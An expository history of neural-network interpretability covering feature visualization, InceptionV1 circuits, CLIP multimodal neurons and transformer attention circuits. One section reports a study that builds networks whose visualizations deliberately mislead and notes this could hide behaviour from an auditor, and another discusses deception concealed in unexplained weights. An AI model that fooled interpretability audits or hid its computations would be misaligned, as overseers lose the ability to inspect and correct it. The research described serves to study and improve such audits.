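Because of neurons like this one, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also made images for directions. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, for example, gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons did. This finding matched a 2017 comparison by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues. It gave some reason to keep studying neurons, and nobody had a good way to choose among the endless other directions.

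Pictures of neurons also did not show how those neurons affected what the network did. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) addressed this by combining feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. It also made pictures of the combined activations at each position in a photograph, so each picture showed a direction that the network had produced in response to that part of the photograph.

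Shan Carter and colleagues extended this from one photograph to a large collection with activation atlases, introduced in *Distill* in 2019. They gathered activation vectors from many images, arranged them on a flat map with similar vectors close together, averaged the vectors in each small area and made an image for each average. The map gives an overview of what a layer represents. But each average can still mix several features, so an atlas does not divide a layer into the separate units needed for a circuit.

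### What came from neuroscience and what did not

Neuroscientists have long asked which stimulus a neuron responds to most strongly. Erhan and colleagues compared their work to neuroscientists' analysis of individual neurons and hoped to compare the higher layers of their networks with the higher visual cortex. Zeiler and Fergus called the image found by activation maximisation the "optimal stimulus". In 2006, Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott published a method for analysing certain mathematical units as receptive fields, including which changes to the stimulus leave a unit's response almost the same. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* cites their paper alongside that of Erhan and colleagues, and shows pictures of both the optimal stimuli and these changes for artificial neurons.

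The technique itself came from machine learning. Computing the gradient requires a formula for every step between the pixels and the neuron, which is available for an artificial network but not for a living brain. The penalties and image generators also came from machine learning, and the table in the diversity term came from style transfer, a method for repainting a photograph in the style of a given picture. Visual design also shaped the work. *Feature Visualization* presents its results through interactive diagrams and thanks Carter for advice on the article's design.

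In 2020, Olah and colleagues credited visual neuroscience with the use of tuning curves, dataset examples and synthetic examples, but not with feature visualization. Neuroscientists have since adopted feature visualization themselves. They have shown synthesised images to animals, and *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) extends the approach to models of human brain scans.

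### Do the pictures show causes?

*Feature Visualization* argued that optimisation separates what causes a neuron to fire from what accompanies the cause. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually contain dogs' faces as well, so a researcher looking at photographs might not know which one the neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues later wrote that feature visualization "establishes a causal link", because everything in the image was put there to make the neuron fire more.

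The patterns in the synthetic image are there because they make the neuron fire, except for any that come from the penalties, the diversity term or an image generator. Separate evidence is needed to show that the same patterns make the neuron fire in photographs, and that a person can tell from the image which patterns those are.

An earlier challenge concerned whether neurons with a clear preference matter much to the network at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each neuron with an index adapted from neuroscience:

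selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite category and μ_rest its average for all the others. A neuron averaging 9 for its favourite and 1 for the rest scores 8/10 = 0.8. The researchers then set neurons (or whole channels) to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's performance suffered.

In a network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing it, with a correlation of 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this effect. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or finding their optimal inputs, might be misleading.

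However, the index measures preferences for categories, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested preferences for features. A good curve detector would probably score low, because curves appear in photographs of nearly everything. Removing one neuron may also do little damage if others carry the same information. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to assume a neuron is important just because it responds to a single category, but it provides little evidence about the curve detectors that circuits researchers later studied. Olah and colleagues answered the wider scepticism by citing thousands of hours spent studying neurons, which supports the claim that many are understandable but does not measure how much they matter.

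### Testing the pictures on people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the images help people predict what a network will do. In the main experiment, ten participants saw pictures that excited a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and pictures that excited it very weakly, then decided which of two new photographs would excite it more. The example pictures were synthetic images made with the 2017 method in some trials and photographs in others.

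Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, which the researchers included only as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People familiar with such networks did no better than others, and participants did not do significantly better on channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations.

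Testing people on photographs may give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues argued that users of these methods mainly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. That is a good reason to use photographs for predicting a network's everyday behaviour, but a weaker one for working out whether a channel responds to eyes or to faces. The test photographs were also chosen from those that activated each channel most and least, so a rough idea of the subject was often enough to answer correctly.

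The follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested how well people understood what causes a channel to activate. The researchers took photographs that strongly excited a channel and made two copies of each photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. The researchers then asked 323 online participants which copy would excite the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

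| Reference pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67 to 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66 to 67% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than the alternatives. Always choosing the copy with the main object less covered would have been correct about 63% of the time. The two lead researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Zimmermann and colleagues note that squares of a fixed size cannot always cover exactly the part that matters. Even so, the supposed advantage of synthetic images did not appear on the task where it should have.

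Individual units have not become easier to interpret as classifiers have improved. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared several networks in similar experiments and found no gain in interpretability from larger models, larger datasets, newer designs or different training methods.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's visualization can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They took a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They then replaced F with a new neuron A. Their design amounts to

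A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, the second term is zero and A equals D. The new neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. When the team gave every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer a misleading visualization in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network they made all 512 visualizations in a layer look nearly the same, with no change in accuracy.

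The trick works because the classifier can recognise synthetic images at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished picture. Someone could use it to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor, though the researchers thought this would rarely be a realistic threat. The trick doesn't show that ordinary training produces such circuits.

Geirhos and colleagues' test of ordinary networks is more relevant. If a synthetic image of a cat shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that visualizations and photographs activated largely different neurons. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a visualization is reliable without already knowing a good deal about the network. They still considered the method useful and called for more reliable versions.

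These results are a strong reason not to use a visualization as the only evidence for what a neuron does. They are a weaker objection to the circuits work, because Olah and colleagues also checked photographs, measured tuning curves and read the weights. The researchers could form a hypothesis from a visualization and then test it with these other methods.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use activation maximisation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same basic update as the 2009 paper. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. It also uses random transformations and penalises large pixel values and abrupt changes.

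Real images remain a common alternative, but they can also be hard to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that early features often respond to only one or a few small patches, so a whole image tells the viewer little. The paper instead shows the patches that activate each feature most strongly.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose generating a range of plausible images instead of looking for the best one. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) is the feature's activation, they draw images from

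q(x) = p(x)e^(βs(x)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly the activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The single most probable image under q is the one that maximises s(x) + (1/β) log p(x). This is the older objective, a(x) − λR(x), with 1/β as λ and −log p(x) as the penalty.

The most probable result can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every real sequence contains dozens of tails. In the same way, the highest-scoring image may look unlike anything the network normally receives. If researchers instead collect photographs that score above a cut-off, many only just pass it, and a small change in the cut-off can change what the feature seems to mean. Zhou and colleagues compared their distribution with such a cut-off in an artificial two-dimensional test, using the same average activation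 for both. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), their distribution was 0.51 away from the original data and the cut-off version was 0.62 away.

For real images, the samples come from a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and the method is applied to features of the vision model DINOv3. The diffusion model is itself a learned prior, so it is still hard to tell what the feature contributes to an image and what the generator contributes.

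## Tracing circuits in an image classifier, 2020 to 2021

Feature visualization gave researchers a first guess about what each neuron detects. In the *Distill* circuits articles, they tested those guesses and used them to read the weights of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues opened the series in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, which makes three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study them rigorously and understand them.
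2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. This claim is called universality.

The team described all three claims as deliberately speculative and noted that other researchers had already suggested versions of the first and third. The team gave detailed examples of features and circuits from InceptionV1. Their only evidence for universality, which they called "anecdotal", was that they had noticed a couple of simple features in several image classifiers, including one trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

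Olah and colleagues modelled their list of claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things, and that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. The third, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The group concluded that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it later turns out to be false.

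"Zoom In" argued that circuits research could continue if universality proved false, but that what was worth studying would change. If every species had completely different parts inside its cells, biologists would learn little about one species from another. If every network had its own features, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important networks and hope that these did not change every year.

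### Ten neurons that detect curves

The main test case was a family of ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Most researchers accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they contain detectors for things like ears and faces. Curves lie somewhere between the two. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

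1. **Feature visualization.** Images optimised to excite the neurons contain curves.
2. **Dataset examples.** The photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted curves.
3. **Synthetic examples.** Drawn curves excite a neuron only near its preferred orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
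4. **Joint tuning.** As a researcher rotates a photograph, one detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts.
5. **Implementation.** The weights leading into the neurons amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. **Use.** The neurons that rely on curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. **A handwritten copy.** Weights set by hand according to the same method produce similar behaviour.

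Hubel and Wiesel could not have made the arguments that relied on the network's weights. Olah and colleagues thought all the arguments together met the standard of evidence used in neuroscience, though they could not rule out that a neuron also responded, in rare cases, to something else.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one of the ten neurons especially closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into clear curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how the neuron had responded. The labels matched the responses well. Clear curves activated the neuron most strongly, and curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation inhibited it most.

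Strong activations are very rare, however. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images labelled as curves seemed to be among those that excited it barely or not at all. The team therefore multiplied each activation level a by its probability P(a) to find how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. With invented numbers, an activation of 1 that occurs in 90 of 1,000 cases contributes 0.09, while an activation of 50 that occurs in only 4 contributes 0.2. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

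This leaves 45% for images that Cammarata had not labelled as either. The team attributed these to noise and labelling errors, since Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer tell whether faint ones were real. To support this explanation, they multiplied each earlier neuron's activation by its weight, which gives its exact contribution to the sum, and made a picture of the result. The pictures showed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. The same technique showed that the neuron responds to the curves in photographs of clocks rather than to the clocks themselves. This is good evidence that curves are the neuron's main trigger, but the 55% figure depends on the labels of one person, Cammarata, who was also one of the researchers.

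Drawn curves allowed more controlled tests. The best ones raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. Angles also excited the neuron, though more weakly, when one of their straight sides lined up with part of its preferred curve. The response grew as the team rounded off an angle. But the detectors are fragile, because barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

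The ten neurons cover orientations unevenly. Their combined tuning curve has two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found additional curve detectors in the gaps. These detectors correspond to combinations of neurons, so researchers who examined one neuron at a time had missed them.

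### Reading a curve from the weights

The curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Between one simple detector and one full detector there are 25 weights, arranged in a grid of 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. Here is a simplified grid with invented numbers:

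| far left | left | middle | right | far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a long arch passes through the five places marked 3, and the simple detector has an activation of 1 at each, the sum is 5 × 3 = 15 and the full detector fires. If the arch lies one row higher, the simple detector is active at the five places marked −1 instead, and the sum is −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The full detector therefore responds to many small pieces of curve that together make a longer one.

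A simple detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arch, so a curve bending the other way inhibits the full detector. If two detectors differ only slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arch where their curves align better. Olah and colleagues got these grids by multiplying two sets of weights that InceptionV1 applies in succession, ignoring a ReLU between them.

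The grids for the other curve detectors look like rotated copies of this one. Features that are transformed copies of one another, with weights transformed to match, are called equivariant. A researcher who understands one of these detectors largely understands them all. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that this symmetry made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler. The circuit has around 50,000 weights and was the largest that anyone had carefully understood at the time.

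To test their understanding, the team rebuilt the circuit. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, with hundreds of neurons over five layers leading to curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the handwritten detectors with the originals on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and found that the two responded similarly.

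This is a demanding test, because a mistaken account of the method would probably not have produced working detectors. It shows that the method is enough to detect drawn curves. But the copy handled the colours and textures of photographs less well than the original, so some of the weights the team left out probably matter too.

### A detector nobody had predicted

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in the layer mixed3a that the team had not expected. They help answer a sceptic who could object that researchers were finding only the features they already had in mind, such as curves, which anyone might have guessed an image classifier would detect. Each neuron responds when one side of its patch contains a high-frequency pattern, meaning fine detail with sharp changes, and the other side contains a smooth, low-frequency one. The photographs that activated one of them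 most strongly included a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background, and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

The team drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the orientation of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies, then plotted each neuron's response. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 neurons covered all 360 degrees.

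The network could have built such detectors in at least two ways. It might have combined earlier neurons that already had an orientation, or it might have arranged neurons with no orientation on opposite sides of a boundary. The weights fit the second way better. The strongest weights came from two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for smooth areas, and all the detectors used the same two groups.

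To check that the groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few simple patterns. If W(n, p) is the weight from earlier neuron n at position p, the approximation is

W(n, p) ≈ hₙH(p) + lₙL(p).

Here hₙ and lₙ give neuron n's share in the high-frequency and low-frequency groups, and neither can be negative. H(p) and L(p) show where each group excites or inhibits the detector, so they can have either sign. For a detector that prefers fine detail on the left, take H to be 1 on the left and −1 on the right, with L the reverse. If fine detail activates the first group by 1 and a smooth area activates the second by 1, the results are:

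| Left side | Right side | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Smooth | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Fine | Fine | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Smooth | Fine | −1 − 1 = −2 |

Further artificial images confirmed that one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, largely regardless of orientation. The approximation does not capture everything. For example, one earlier neuron that contributes to the high-frequency group already seems to have some spatial structure.

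In the next layer, the detectors mainly help find the boundaries of objects, since a camera often leaves the background out of focus. Eight of the 20 neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to the detectors take part in boundary detection. These neurons usually respond the same way whichever side has the finer detail.

The team found similar detectors at similar depths in three other classifiers. They were 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and 33% of the way through InceptionV4, the same depth as in InceptionV1. The weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and the related InceptionV3 also divided into high-frequency and low-frequency patterns. This supports universality more strongly than a resemblance between two neurons would, because the detectors are also built in the same way.

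The evidence for shared features still covers only a handful of convolutional networks, trained mostly on the same photographs. When 80,000 Hours asked whether similar training images might explain the shared features, Olah replied that networks trained to recognise places share many early features with ImageNet classifiers but differ more in later layers. As a harder test, Olah and colleagues proposed finding a feature in an artificial network first and then discovering it in a brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate, and researchers later looked for them in mice.

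### Dog heads, cars and superposition

Higher layers contain circuits for whole objects. Because ImageNet has many dog breeds, InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. In one four-layer circuit, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

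A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left = ReLU(l − r), right = ReLU(r − l), head = left + right.

The result is 1 if only one of l and r is 1, and 0 if both are. The circuit therefore behaves somewhat like "one or the other, but not both". A simpler design could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The weights in the real circuit also depend on position, so a neuron for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side. Some connections bypass the two pathways, so this account is incomplete.

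If the explanation is correct, damage to one pathway should affect how the network classifies animals facing one way. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result supports the explanation, though the slides do not include an error rate.

Polysemantic neurons are much harder to analyze. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which a researcher cannot examine separately. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge for the circuits programme. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with purer features or to train networks that did not mix meanings.

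The team found a clue to the origin of such neurons in layer mixed4c's car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally pure car detector. Instead, the mixed4c detector feeds into many neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. The team named this superposition.

In this circuit, the network separates out cars before mixing them with dogs, which counts against the explanation that neurons mix the two because the network never learned to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggested that this mixing, called superposition, saves neurons and does little harm because a photograph rarely contains both a car and a dog. A later neuron can recognise a car from the particular combination of dog neurons that the car activates.

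The weights show that the mixing happens, but in 2020 the reason for it was only a hypothesis. The hypothesis rested on a few cases in one network, and the team had not measured how the mixing benefited InceptionV1. Much of the later research nevertheless started from superposition.

Rotated copies, separate cases that later combine, and superposition all appeared repeatedly. The team called such patterns circuit motifs, a term from systems biology. Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry introduced the idea to Cammarata, who brought it to the team. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah credited the biologist Uri Alon as one of the pioneers of the approach. Systems biology gave the team a name for these patterns and a reason to look for repetition, but the team still found each motif by examining weights.

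### Neurons for people and topics

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (March 2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues turned from InceptionV1 to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP has separate parts for images and text, and they studied the image part. Near its end, they found neurons that respond to the same subject in several forms. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider".

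Goh and colleagues compared this neuron with Quian Quiroga and colleagues' Halle Berry cell, which also responded to photographs, drawings and a written name. They contrasted both with a face-detecting InceptionV1 neuron, which responds to photographs of people but not significantly to drawn faces or text. They found no neuron specifically for Jennifer Aniston, but a neuron for *Friends* fires for her.

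Like the cells in people, these neurons also respond to things related to their main subject. The team collected about 650 images that excited a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees and labelled them by hand. More than 90% of the images that raised its activation by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon excited it more weakly. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a neuron for each person.

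*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* avoids the name "grandmother neuron" because the neurons also respond to related things. Goh and colleagues avoided "concept neuron" too, because they feared people would read too much into the results. They preferred to think of the neurons as topic detectors. Of 50 neurons sampled from one layer, they judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with understandable parts, and 6% still unexplained. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%.

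CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron, nor a clear combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They supposed that the model encoded the information as a direction in its activations or in some more complicated form.

The results led to a prediction that anyone could check. If the same neurons respond to objects and to written words, writing on an object should mislead the model. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. The test made CLIP choose among short labels, and the word was in the picture, so CLIP may still have detected the meerkat. Olah thought some people overestimated the safety problem, but he valued the result because it turned a claim about neurons into a prediction about behaviour.

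CLIP's training may explain part of the striking resemblance to the human cells more simply than a shared mechanism would. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so a neuron that links a picture of Spider-Man with his name helps it do that. The human cells were in a brain region important for memory, in people who had learned in a completely different way.

The team found the neurons without guidance from neuroscience. Goh and Michael Petrov discovered the Spider-Man neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. Cammarata then made the connection to the brain, which became the framing of the whole article.

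### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues were also trying to settle how to judge this kind of work. They borrowed a distinction from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers share a paradigm, so they broadly agree on what to study, which methods to use and what counts as a good result. Researchers without a paradigm struggle to make progress, and Tom McGrath of DeepMind had pointed out to the team that interpretability seemed to be in this position.

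Some machine learning researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, while human-computer interaction researchers preferred to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network more as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it and testing whether they are true.

It is hard to make a precise and true statement about a whole network, but easier to make one about a small circuit, because researchers can change the circuit's weights and compare the result with their prediction. If the circuit is small enough, they can work out its behaviour mathematically. The team hoped that people could eventually break down statements about a network's behaviour into statements about circuits, which would serve as a foundation for the field. In 2020, no one had yet explained a whole network in this way.

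The team used the comparison with the microscope to answer another worry, that pictures of neurons were too qualitative to be science. By their account, scientists made little use of microscopes for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was qualitative too, and it changed biology. The example shows that a qualitative result can matter, but only the tests on particular circuits can support the claim that features are the right units for understanding a network.

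Neuroscientists contributed more directly to those tests. In the acknowledgements, the team thanked them for sharing hard-won lessons about weaknesses in the team's methods. Brian Wandell had pressed the team about tuning curves and urged them to study families of neurons. Both suggestions are central to the work on curves and high-low frequency detectors. The team also thanked Bruno Olshausen, one of the originators of sparse coding, for comments and support.

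### Early doubts

The scepticism went well beyond method. Some researchers thought that image classifiers relied mainly on texture, or that meaningful neurons mattered less than uninterpretable ones. Olah recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that a respected colleague had once dismissed all interpretability research as "bullshit". This scepticism was one reason for studying circuits small enough for others to check every step.

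When *Zoom In* appeared, readers concerned about AI safety worried that researchers might give convincing explanations of 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% hid something dangerous, such as deception or a learned optimiser. One reply was to build a new system from only the 95% that people understood and measure how much worse it performed. A large drop in performance would show that the explanation had missed something important. Others suggested training networks to be easier to interpret, so that the unexplained part would shrink.

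Another reply was that something as complex as deception would be unlikely to end up in the obscure 5% by chance, and would probably stay hidden only if the system were concealing it. A critic answered that ordinary training might produce important computations that are hard to untangle. The curve circuit could not settle this disagreement, because it showed only that one important computation was understandable.

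Someone else asked whether understanding small parts would help at all. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to simple rules, predicting what one square will do next is trivial, but there is no obvious shortcut for predicting the whole grid a million steps later. The reply was that a trained network differs from an arbitrary computation because it has learned from the real world, which contains regular things like trees and cars. A network will therefore plausibly contain some understandable structure, though that structure may not be simple enough for people to follow.

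Size was the most practical difficulty, and Olah called it the main downside of the approach. The curve circuit had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models of 2021 had hundreds of billions. He expected better models to have clearer features in some respects, and hoped that motifs would let researchers understand many circuits at once. If circuits were like cells, researchers might also find larger structures like tissues and closely examine only those that mattered for safety. He considered automated analysis a reasonable fallback, but preferred that people themselves understand the networks.

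## Reading transformers: attention circuits and induction heads, 2021 to 2022

When Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic turned from image classifiers to language models, they could not simply reuse the feature visualization that had worked on InceptionV1. Feature visualization changes an image in tiny steps, which works because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Text consists of separate tokens, and no token lies a small step from "cat" in the direction of "dog". Researchers can compute a gradient for the vector that a model assigns to a token, but following it usually leads to a vector that belongs to no token. For example, if "cat" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), and one step along the gradient turns "cat" into (0.9, 0.2), the nearest token is still "cat", so converting the vector back to text undoes the step.

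The neurons were also harder to understand. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that they struggled to form hypotheses about most of them. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. The team had some reason to expect neurons to be easier to interpret, because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which should leave room for each neuron to have one meaning. They suspected that the cause was superposition, which later became a research subject of its own.

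They therefore left out the feed-forward layers and trained small transformers with only one or two layers, all of them attention layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, by comparison, had 96 of each kind. Leaving out the feed-forward layers made the mathematics manageable but limited what the results could explain, since these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The team called the omission a major weakness.

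### The residual stream as a sum

Each token enters the model as a list t, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies t by an embedding matrix W_E to get the first residual stream vector. Each attention head then adds its output to this vector. At the end, the model multiplies the resulting vector by an unembedding matrix W_U to get a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

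Because the heads only ever add to the stream, its final value is a sum, and so are the logits:

logits = W_U W_E t + W_U (output of head 1) + W_U (output of head 2) + …

A researcher can therefore calculate how much each head contributes directly to the score of any possible next token. Elhage and colleagues left out biases and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors each layer reads, because they could largely absorb both into the other weights.

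The same property connects layers that are far apart. If an early layer writes to the stream with a matrix W_out and a later layer reads from it with a matrix W_in, the product W_in W_out gives the strength of the connection between them. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights. The *Distill* team had multiplied out the weights leading to curve detectors across neighbouring layers, and virtual weights let researchers do the same for distant ones.

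A single entry in the residual stream has no special meaning, however. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This is one reason the team studied the paths through the stream rather than the stream itself.

Another reason is that the stream is crowded. With about four times as many neurons in each layer as the stream has dimensions, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer have about 100 times as many, and all of them have to send their results through the stream. The team saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative.

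### Where a head looks and what it copies

In the usual description, an attention head multiplies the vector x at each position by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.

To update position i, the head multiplies its query by the key at every position up to i, which gives a score for each. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_O. Substituting the definitions gives two short formulas:

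scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ.

The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. Elhage and colleagues called W_Qᵀ W_K, or W_QK, the query-key circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. They called W_O W_V, or W_OV, the output-value circuit, which determines what the head outputs from the tokens it attends to.

Researchers can study the QK and OV circuits separately. They can run the model once to record every attention weight, then run it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, an attention-only model's logits are a linear function of the tokens, since softmax was the only nonlinear step. Computing W_QK and W_OV explicitly would be a very inefficient way to run a transformer, but it makes the model's parameters much easier to read.

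### Expanding a one-layer model

A model with no layers can only use the current token to predict the next one. Its logits are W_U W_E t, so at best it can learn bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

Adding one attention layer and multiplying everything out gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U Wʰ_OV W_E) tⱼ,

where h runs over the heads. The team called this a path expansion, because each term follows one route from the input tokens to the logits. The direct path supplies bigram statistics. Each head adds a term of its own, and its attention scores come from a similar product, tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ Wʰ_QK W_E) tⱼ.

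Both products in brackets are tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table shows how strongly the current token attends to each earlier token, and the output-value table shows which next tokens become more likely as a result. Together they describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind", in which "keep" may come much earlier.

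The tables also explained a strange kind of mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.8, and that "keep" adds 5 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay" at full attention. The head then adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to both scores after either "keep … in" or "keep … at", because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which token is attending to it. This helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" by the same amount. The team often found such errors in real heads.

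Most heads in these one-layer models mainly copied. When a head attended to a token, it made that token more likely to come next, but it attended only to tokens that were plausible there. The team used eigenvalues to count such heads. If multiplying a vector by a matrix only scales the vector, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. A positive eigenvalue in the output-value table means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in one model had mostly positive ones. This is strong evidence of copying, though not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

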